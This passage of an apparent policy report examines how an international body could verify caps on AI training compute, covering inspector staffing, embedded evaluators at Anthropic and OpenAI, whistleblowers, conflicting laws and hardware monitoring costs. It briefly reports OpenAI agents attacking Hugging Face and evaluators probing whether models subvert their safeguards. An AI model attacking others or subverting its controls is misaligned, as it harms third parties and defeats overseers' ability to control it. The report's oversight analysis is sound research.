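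The next most important factor is whether inspectors are permanently on site. If seals and cameras replaced the inspectors who watch repairs, and two inspectors spent one week a month at each site, the verifier's total would fall to about 59 people, not counting travel time. With permanent inspectors, a fourth site would add about 18 people, not counting those who watch repairs, however few chips it held. A developer with many small sites would therefore be more expensive to inspect than one with a few large ones.

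The estimate leaves out the search for hidden data centres and the work of vetting equipment before anyone installs it.

### How existing bodies compare

The verifier would have 109 people, about as many as the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who numbered more than 100 in 2025. The institute had a budget of about £66 million a year. Its staff have the most relevant skills for testing models, but it relies on companies' cooperation and does not guard data centres. The European Union's AI Office had somewhat more than 125 people in 2025. It has legal powers over developers, though many of its staff work on policy or on promoting the use of AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is smaller. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

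Arms-control bodies have more experience of inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has in recent years had around 300 inspectors and spent roughly €150 million a year on this work. Its inspections are fairly comparable to counting and sealing chips, but less so to checking what the chips compute, because enriched uranium is still there at the next visit, whereas an accelerator can switch from inference to training and back between visits.

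The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with roughly 500 staff and €80 million a year, offers a precedent for permanent presence. Its inspectors stayed at plants that were destroying chemical weapons and monitored them around the clock. But those plants were disposing of something their owners had agreed to give up, while an AI data centre would have to go on earning money with inspectors inside. (All these are rounded figures from the years up to 2025, so they are useful only for rough comparison.)

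### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have begun to admit outside staff voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which the evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

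By 15 October, six METR employees had offices at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed.

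Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

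OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary a great deal:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the safeguards meant to control them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that OpenAI did not intend, in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It may set its own priorities within that run.
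- Transluce may use only the models and documents, and speak only to the researchers, that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal calculations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's access "scoped", but stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would let readers see which questions the team could not answer.

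The fullest published result so far comes from a separate METR study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks for a few questions about one company that had invited the researchers in. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

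METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. An international verifier would face the same objection, and governments that could not see the evidence would have to trust the people who had seen it.

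AI tools might reduce the work, but early experience is discouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher had six days at OpenAI to investigate. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones. Rival states would also have to agree on whose AI to use.

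### Interviews

Staff may know about a violation that leaves little trace in the records, and inspectors can question several of them and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues think better lie-detection technology might help, but they warn that it could be abused.

How well an interview programme works depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose the example developer has 2,000 employees and 20 of them know about a secret training run. Fifteen randomly chosen interviews would have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20, and a hundred would have about a 64 per cent chance. If the developer chose the interviewees, it could reduce the chance to zero by leaving out those 20. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least prevent a manager from listening.

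Even when inspectors reach the right person, that person may lie, and an honest answer may be hard to use. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A treaty should at least let the verifier use an employee's statement as grounds for a search, even if the developer does not confirm it.

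### Whistleblowers and state pressure

Whistleblower programmes rely on employees to come forward. Baker and colleagues propose that employees report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Wasil and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers secure anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and payment for verified information. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the financial penalties that result from their reports. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' funds at the investment bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

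A large conspiracy is harder to keep secret than a small one. If each participant independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 per cent with 50 participants, but less than 10 per cent with five. A developer would therefore try to keep the group small and pick people it trusted. AI agents could help keep the group small by doing work that once needed a larger team.

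The calculation also assumes that participants decide independently, which is doubtful when a government is involved. A state that ordered the violation could threaten every participant at once, monitor their communications and punish their relatives. Some would stay silent without being threatened because they believed they were serving their country, and they might see a reward from an international body as payment for spying. The Merrill Lynch whistleblowers had their own government on their side, so their case is weak evidence for how a treaty programme would perform.

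Wasil and colleagues warn that an adversary might physically or digitally block employees from contacting the verifier. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews, an idea they credit to Baker. If inspectors spoke privately to many employees on every visit, an employee with something to report would not have to seek out an inspector and would be harder to identify afterwards. The agreement could also allow witnesses to move abroad with their families, though a government that was breaking the rules might not let them leave.

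### Finding people whom both sides accept

The shortage is worst among evaluators who understand frontier models. METR names 25 technical staff on its website, and the six people inside Anthropic are equal in number to about a quarter of that group. Under the staffing estimate above, checking a single developer would take 12 evaluators. The other jobs are easier to fill because inspectors who check seals and count chips need training and discipline but do not have to be machine-learning researchers.

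The problem of pay can be partly solved. METR's *Careers* page says that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies. But employees of those companies may also own shares, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A treaty body could need a special pay scale for a few specialists. It could also borrow staff from national institutes, but then the developer would wonder whether the borrowed staff were still working for their own governments.

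METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it large amounts of free computing. Gyges argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic to act as a check. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

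Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto weakens his case somewhat. His point about authority still holds, because the company chose its evaluator and no law requires it to continue the arrangement. The obvious remedy is for the verifier to choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund that the developers contribute to. Either side could object to a particular person because of past jobs, investments or close relationships.

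Rules against leaks can worsen the shortage. According to The Indian Express, the negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic has therefore had METR separate the embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. A treaty could require the same separation, but assigning six people exclusively to each of three developers would occupy the equivalent of nearly three-quarters of METR's listed technical staff.

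Nationality is another difficulty. The United States would be reluctant to give a Chinese engineer access to its leading models, and China would have the same objection to an American. A national security clearance would not help much, because it shows only that the engineer's own government trusts them, which could make the other side more suspicious.

The IAEA lets states refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced ones. An AI agreement could limit refusals so that a state could not gradually remove everyone who understood its systems. It could also send inspectors in mixed pairs, or use citizens of third countries whom both sides have vetted. The pool of suitable third-country evaluators would be small, and Harack and colleagues' proposal to bar assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years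 would shrink it further. People who accepted such a ban would probably expect to be paid for those years.

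## What changes when many companies in several jurisdictions must comply?

The 109 people in the staffing estimate could start work only if every company that controls a chip, cable or building let them. The example developer owns the 50,000 accelerators in its largest data centre, but suppose that a property company owns the building and supplies the power and cooling. The developer rents its other 50,000 accelerators from two cloud companies, one of them abroad. An agreement that placed duties only on the developer would not bind these three companies, whose cooperation the verifier also needs.

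### Who must act at each site

| Task | Largest site | The two rented sites | Chip maker's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips and report moves | Developer | Cloud company, as the chips' owner | Reports each chip when it leaves the factory |
| Keep attestation switched on | Developer | Cloud company | Signs the system software and corrects flaws |
| Install the network gateway | Developer, with the building owner's consent | Cloud company | None |
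| Install power meters | Building owner on the main supply, developer at the racks | Cloud company | None |
| Keep the workload log | Developer | Developer for the purpose of each job, cloud company for chips and times | None |
| Hand over weights, code and prompts | Developer | Developer | None |
| Let inspectors in | Developer and building owner | Cloud company, and its landlord if it has one | Opens its factories, or has its suppliers do so |

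Contracts between these companies do not fill the gaps. A developer's promise to give the verifier access to all its computing does not bind the owner of a building. A cloud customer normally buys computing time without any right to enter the building, so the developer may have no right of entry to pass on. The cloud company will also have promised confidentiality to its other customers, and a gateway on a shared link would record their traffic too.

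The records are divided in the same way. The cloud company's bills show how much chip time the developer used but not what it was for, and the developer does not know what the chips did after it gave them back. Suppose the foreign cloud company may resell accelerators that the developer isn't using, and that other customers have 2,000 of the 20,000 on average. Over a year, those 2,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the example cap. If the buyer were secretly working for the developer, the developer's log would show nothing wrong. The verifier would also need the cloud company's records, including its customers' real identities.

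If an agreement required developers to rent only from cloud companies that accept inspection, a dishonest developer could still rent through a company that nobody connects with it. Governments would therefore have to place duties on each company directly. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would do this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that host them would each register with a government and submit to inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell the chips.

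A chip maker can impose some duties through its terms of sale, as Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies shows, but only on its own customers. If a foreign cloud company's government did not join the agreement, inspectors would have no legal right to enter the company's data center. The developer's home government could then forbid the developer to use that data center, but it would need a way to detect violations.

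### What existing laws open to outsiders

The European Union has the broadest legal power to examine a model. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do the work. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and developers that refuse face fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, or when its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk.

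Draft procedural rules for these evaluations also listed access to model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The draft required the model's provider to give this access, but a provider that rents its servers would need the host's cooperation.

American states have started by requiring disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for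 the audit, without redactions, but the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

California passed two further laws in September 2026 to organise the market for such checks. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate expert "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from selling the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

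At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The National Law Review notes that the accord has no legal force and leaves open who may audit, what auditors must test and whether anyone will publish the results.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must disclose or open | When it applies |
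|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, evaluation powers | Providers of general-purpose models | Information on request; the model and its source code, to the Commission or its experts | Since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, serious incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
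| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state designation | Their methods and changes in funding; developers take part voluntarily | Agency must set criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Sellers of covered AI audits | Registration, and a signed report to the audited company | From January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours; also a statement of ownership and contacts | From January 2027 |
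| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | Explanations of training data and algorithms when inspectors ask; security assessments for services that can sway public opinion | Since August 2023 |
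| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |

None of these is an international verification regime. None gives foreign inspectors a right of entry or requires a chip register, a network gateway or a search for undeclared computing. The Illinois audit comes closest to an inspection, but it mainly checks whether a company published the required documents and followed a safety framework it wrote itself. An auditor could do this properly without learning how many accelerators the company had.

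The penalties were also not designed to deter a government-backed violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $3 million every hour and a half.

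### Conflicts with other laws

Data-protection law may require a company to delete data that a verifier wants it to keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long companies may store personal data and often lets people have their data erased. A company may keep data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member-state law. A contract with a foreign verifier would not be enough, so European governments would have to write the retention period into their own law.

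Erasure also leaves gaps in the evidence. If one record in 1,000 were erased at users' request, a sample of 3,200 would contain about three gaps, as many as the false records in the earlier example. A developer could delete its false records and claim that users had asked for the erasure. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a dated list of erasure requests before the verifier drew the sample, and keep a few of the requests, chosen at random, for inspectors to check. Sending records to a trusted cluster abroad could breach limits on transferring personal data. A cluster inside each jurisdiction would avoid this if only a pass or fail result left the building.

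All three state laws allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets or US national security. An international verifier could not work with such an open-ended exemption, because a government might consider the number and location of its chips a security matter. The agreement would have to list the facts that nobody may redact. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial models during checks, but that it would be unwise to rely on it for state secrets if a country like the United States or China were trying to break it. If so, trade secrets should be easier to negotiate over than state secrets.

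Export controls could delay the verifier's own equipment. A trusted cluster works best if the verifier supplies its chips, but the United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators for repeating training segments could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so the exporting government would want to know who would guard them and who would take them back afterwards. Many countries also license exports of some encryption equipment, which a gateway may contain. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even if it happens in a meeting. The parties would need a standing exemption for listed equipment, designs and staff, because licensing could otherwise delay each repair.

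Some cloud companies also serve armed forces. If military and commercial customers shared a data hall, the same gateway and power meter would cover both, and most governments would refuse to connect these devices. Existing laws avoid this issue because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk.

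A treaty could require military work to be done in separate halls, with their own power supply and outside links, and let inspectors count the chips there without examining what they compute. But 5,000 accelerators in such a hall could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than half the example cap. The parties would have to limit the number of exempt chips or accept a large gap in what they could verify. Harack suggests that a state could at least prove that its civilian computers were doing civilian work. This would stop the military from borrowing commercial chips, but would leave the military halls unchecked.

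Rival companies that agree among themselves to slow down could violate competition law, which in the United States and the EU generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict output. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly on safety standards, and SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. Companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on a method for counting operations than by agreeing on a limit to the number they perform. A cap set by governments would protect the companies better than a private pledge, provided each country's law clearly required them to obey it.

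If the reports also published detailed computing figures every two weeks, competitors might be able to tell when a company was about to finish a model. Developers could instead send the details to the verifier and publish only broad shares of computing use.

### One training run under several definitions

The three state laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and count later fine-tuning toward it. They also cover a developer that has only started training a model of that size. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The example developer's largest site would pass the European threshold in less than six days and the state threshold after about 58. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but would not fall under the state laws.

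Even the shared threshold can be interpreted in different ways. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a definition that counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic or specifying whether repeated calculations count. If a developer declares 7 × 10²⁵ operations but its chips repeated half of them to save memory, the hardware performed 1.05 × 10²⁶. Including the repeated operations moves the total from below the threshold to above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update these definitions, and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

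Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company operating in all three states would presumably follow the shortest deadline, but its lawyers must make several decisions about the same event because the deadlines start at different points.

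These conflicts are mostly about paperwork. Harack argues that a single verification system could show compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would reduce costs. For training, this would require one shared record of the number format, declared operations and repeated operations. Each jurisdiction could then apply its own threshold to the same figures.

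Getting governments to accept the same evidence is harder. The three state laws allow this in a limited form, letting a developer meet some of their requirements by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. In California and New York this covers incident reporting, while Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole act only if those rules also required independent audits. A federal law that implemented a training cap would not automatically qualify, so a developer could have international inspectors in its data centres and still need a separate audit under Illinois law.

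### Companies that fit badly

Small developers would struggle with permanent inspection, because the earlier estimate was that each extra site needs about 18 people, regardless of its size. A company with 1,000 accelerators would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a permanent inspectorate there would be hard to justify. Many small companies rent their chips, and inspectors at one large cloud company could cover hundreds of these companies. The registered company would then need only a short log and an occasional rerun.

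Revenue is a poor measure of which companies are small. In the state laws, the extra duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and avoid the yearly audit in Illinois. A verifier would do better to set companies' duties by the number of accelerators they control. But not every dangerous model can be identified by counting chips, and the California legislature found that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future.

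When a developer publishes open weights, which anyone can download, anyone can also hash the public file and confirm that it is the version that passed a test. But other people can then train the model further, remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. A rule that allows only tested models would have to apply to every company that serves such a model on a large scale, and the original publisher could not control those companies.

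The legal status of someone who modifies an open model is also unclear. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The state laws count the original training together with later modifications, so the company could be a frontier developer even though it did less than a fifth of the computation. It would have no records of the original training. Publishers could reduce this problem by releasing the weights with a signed statement of the compute used.

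Astral Codex Ten reports that after 2030, Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models and instead require companies to publish the research behind their models. Others with enough chips could then build comparable models. The essay supports Plan A overall but calls the ban a real loss of freedom, and it warns that a government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

Companies that train a model together across borders could each stay below a limit that they exceed as a group. If three companies in three countries each contributed 4 × 10²⁵ operations to one model, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, which should cover such a project. California's definitions have no equivalent. Even the broader definitions don't help if each country's inspectors see only a third of the work.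 The agreement would have to treat the group as one developer, make one member responsible for the whole training run, and require every member to commit to the weights it received and passed on.

Long-distance training by many small participants is a less urgent threat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Three companies with large data centres joined by a fast connection would be a more realistic threat.

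### Who should run the inspections?

A single international inspectorate would apply the same methods everywhere. It could add up the parts of a training run split across borders and compare a foreign cloud company's records with the developer's log. It would also prevent governments from certifying their own companies and developers from choosing their own inspectors. However, each state would have to pass laws letting the inspectors into private buildings, and the inspectorate would hold sensitive information about every major developer, so one leak could do widespread damage. The shortage of evaluators acceptable to both the United States and China would affect an international inspectorate most.

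Under mutual recognition, each state's national inspectors would check the companies on its territory, and other states would accept their findings. This could start sooner because some governments already have the necessary powers. The EU can also call on 60 independent experts it appointed in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Each developer's secrets would stay with its own government.

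That arrangement could work between allies, but between rivals it fails in the most important case, when the inspecting government has ordered a violation or is helping to hide it. American states can accept federal rules as equivalent because federal auditors are unlikely to conceal a violation from Illinois on behalf of a hostile power. The US and Chinese governments could not make the same assumption about each other's certificates.

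Private auditors under common standards would be the quickest to organise. Illinois forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire another one next year. Auditors can also depend on developers for their tools. The Next Web reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR used them to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An auditor hired by the developer would also have no authority over a cloud company or landlord, and no way to find a secret site.

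An international inspectorate with a narrow job is probably the best choice for an agreement between rival powers. It would keep the chip register, choose the random samples, secure the trusted clusters and take part in visits. National inspectors would accompany the international staff and handle entry, safety and local law. Private auditors could test models under domestic rules and check the developer's log before it reached the inspectorate. Their findings would count as evidence, but no state would have to accept them as proof.

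Common standards would be useful whichever body did the work. They would have to specify the format of the log, the tolerance for rounding differences, the conversion between chip types and the treatment of missing records. SB 813 is a modest precedent for avoiding duplicate audits. Under it, the California agency is to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

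### The surveillance objection

Critics of Plan A have called its chip regulation "Orwellian" and a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten. They fear that a system able to find every AI chip would need to watch everyone who owns a computer, and that governments would use it for other purposes.

The essay replies that the rules would mostly affect chip factories, large buyers and data centres. It compares them with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones do not contain one. The essay cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, possible responses under Plan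 A would be to limit it through tradable permits or to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

The essay estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from roughly the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory burden. This is an uncertain guess. According to a footnote, the author first estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

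This is a good answer to the fear of chip registration itself, because inspecting a few hundred large buildings does not require searching homes. It is a weaker answer to the concern about power, because Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in registered data centres. Either government could then stop lawful work as well as dangerous work, and companies in third countries would have little say.

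The essay also says little about the records that other verification tools need. To make recomputation possible, a developer may have to keep everyone's conversations with its models, perhaps for a year. The sampling would expose very few of them. If 100,000 accelerators produced 200 million tokens a second in replies of 1,000 tokens, and the verifier picked 3,200 replies a month, any particular reply would have about a one in 160 million chance of being picked. The stored copies are the greater danger, since a court, a police force or a thief could seek access to all of them. Plan A itself calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, but a developer that kept nothing could not supply a conversation for a rerun. Sampling quickly and then deleting the records would remove most of the danger, but it would make late whistleblower reports much harder to check.

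## How long would installation take, and what would it cost?

Even an inspectorate with full legal powers would need equipment that hardly any data centre has today. Published estimates of installation time range from a few weeks to five years, largely because they cover different things.

### Two test systems

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with 23 policy recommendations, six of them about verification technology.

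Two companies are already building test systems, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo will use DiFR, the method that tolerates rounding differences. It is also working on memory wipes, in which a verifier fills a chip's memory with random data and asks for the data back. If the chip returns all of the data, it had no room for a hidden model.

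The other company, Lucid Computing, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is sensible because a company hoping to sell a device has little reason to publicise an attack that defeated it. Amodo does not name the government or say who pays for its own pilot, and its post includes no results from either project.

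Cankaya and colleagues think a small test system with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server would represent a large site fairly well, because a larger site mostly needs more of the same hardware. This is plausible for hashing speed, but less convincing for false alarms, which increase with the number of chips, or for guarding a building with hundreds of technicians. They expect physical security and red-teaming to become the main difficulties at full scale.

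### From one rack to 100,000 accelerators

Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration gateway to cost less than the engineers' time. Five engineers would cost $500,000 over six months, assuming each costs $200,000 a year.

The parts for a full-sized gateway cost little more. Cankaya's *Research Note* estimates their cost for a site with 200,000 accelerators. It puts replies to users at about 600 gigabits a second and allows for 100 times as much in case other traffic is heavy. That requires about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost.

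The table scales these figures to the example developer's 100,000 accelerators, which would cost about $4.65 billion at the same price per chip. It also includes a trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators, the size assumed earlier for repeating segments of training.

| Equipment | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway parts | Half the cost for 200,000 accelerators | $0.4 million |
| Taps on links to storage | 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centres' cost | $14–23 million |
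| Taps on optical links between accelerators | 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centres' cost | $9–70 million |
| Drives for a year of replies | Earlier estimate for 100,000 accelerators | €22.5 million |
| Trusted cluster | 1,000 accelerators at the same price per chip | $47 million |

Counting a euro as roughly a dollar, the total is between $90 million and $165 million, or about 2 to 3.5 per cent of what the data centres cost. Cankaya thinks companies and governments will accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The gateway easily meets the 1 per cent target, but the whole package does not. The total excludes design work, security testing, enclosures, staff and the computing overhead of any cryptographic proofs.

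Lost sales could cost more than the equipment. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 accelerators earns $100,000 a day by selling 50 billion tokens at $2 per million. At that rate, shutting down the example fleet for a day would lose about $39 million in sales, nearly 90 times the cost of the gateway parts. Real losses would be lower, since many of the chips are used for research or sit idle.

Working on one group at a time would avoid a general shutdown. If each group were offline for eight hours while internal taps were installed, the developer would lose about $13 million in sales across the whole fleet. One crew would need 130 days to finish, and four crews about a month. A large training run depends on many groups at once, so the developer would want the work done between runs.

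### Months for a device, years for a system

| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues | A demonstration gateway | A few months |
| Cankaya | Retrofitting an existing data centre | Weeks or months, as a design target |
| Harack and colleagues | Designing, building and deploying devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months |
| Harack and colleagues | Verifying rules on data-centre computing at scale | A few years of intense work |
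| Scher and Thiergart | Adding secure processors and enclosures to existing hardware | 1 to 3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Making more secure chips and replacing most older ones | 2 to 5 years |

Harack and colleagues' two figures are compatible because a factory could produce a simple device quickly, while their full scheme also needs a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and guard. In their summary, they rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This rating already allows for difficult conditions, such as training spread efficiently over many small sites and rules that cover secret military uses, so a narrower agreement might need less time. But they also say many questions about the difficulty, cost and duration of the network-based approach remain unanswered.

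All these figures are expert judgments, since nobody has yet equipped a large data centre in this way.

### What would hold up the work

Manufacturing should not delay the gateways much. By Cankaya's figures, gateways for 100,000 accelerators need only about 75 programmable chips and 150 transceivers, all of types already on sale. Taps inside the data centre are harder to supply. The verifier could use optical switches to choose unpredictably which links to sample, but Cankaya considers the supply of these switches a potential bottleneck. Some existing fibre links would also need new transceivers before a tap could split their light.

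Copper cables, common within racks, are even harder to monitor. A simple splitter cannot copy an electrical signal at these speeds, so the maker of the switches or signal boosters would have to add a monitoring output. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. Copper is also carrying more traffic as companies connect more accelerators within each rack.

Mutual vetting could easily take longer than manufacturing. An attacker can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret, so the parties would want their own specialists to attack it first. They would also need a trial period to learn what ordinary faults look like. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as a violation, but that a cheat could take advantage if the verifier routinely excused such errors. The earlier estimate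 for power monitors on individual chips was that 1,000 accelerators would have to run for 100 days to demonstrate a tolerable false-alarm rate.

Each company would also need its own software changes and wiring plan. Some data centres keep storage traffic and traffic between accelerators on separate networks, while others mix them. Google's largest groups of TPUs contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without sending traffic through a tap placed between groups. At the speed assumed for the example developer, 9,000 chips would reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations in under eleven months. A tap layout that works for one developer may therefore leave a large gap at another.

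Waiting for chips with better built-in security would avoid some of this work, but the old chips would remain. If the example developer doubled its fleet every year and bought only the new type, new chips would make up three-quarters of the fleet after two years. The original 100,000 could still reach the cap in about 29 days. The agreement would have to provide for retiring them, retrofitting them or keeping inspectors beside them.

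### An order of introduction

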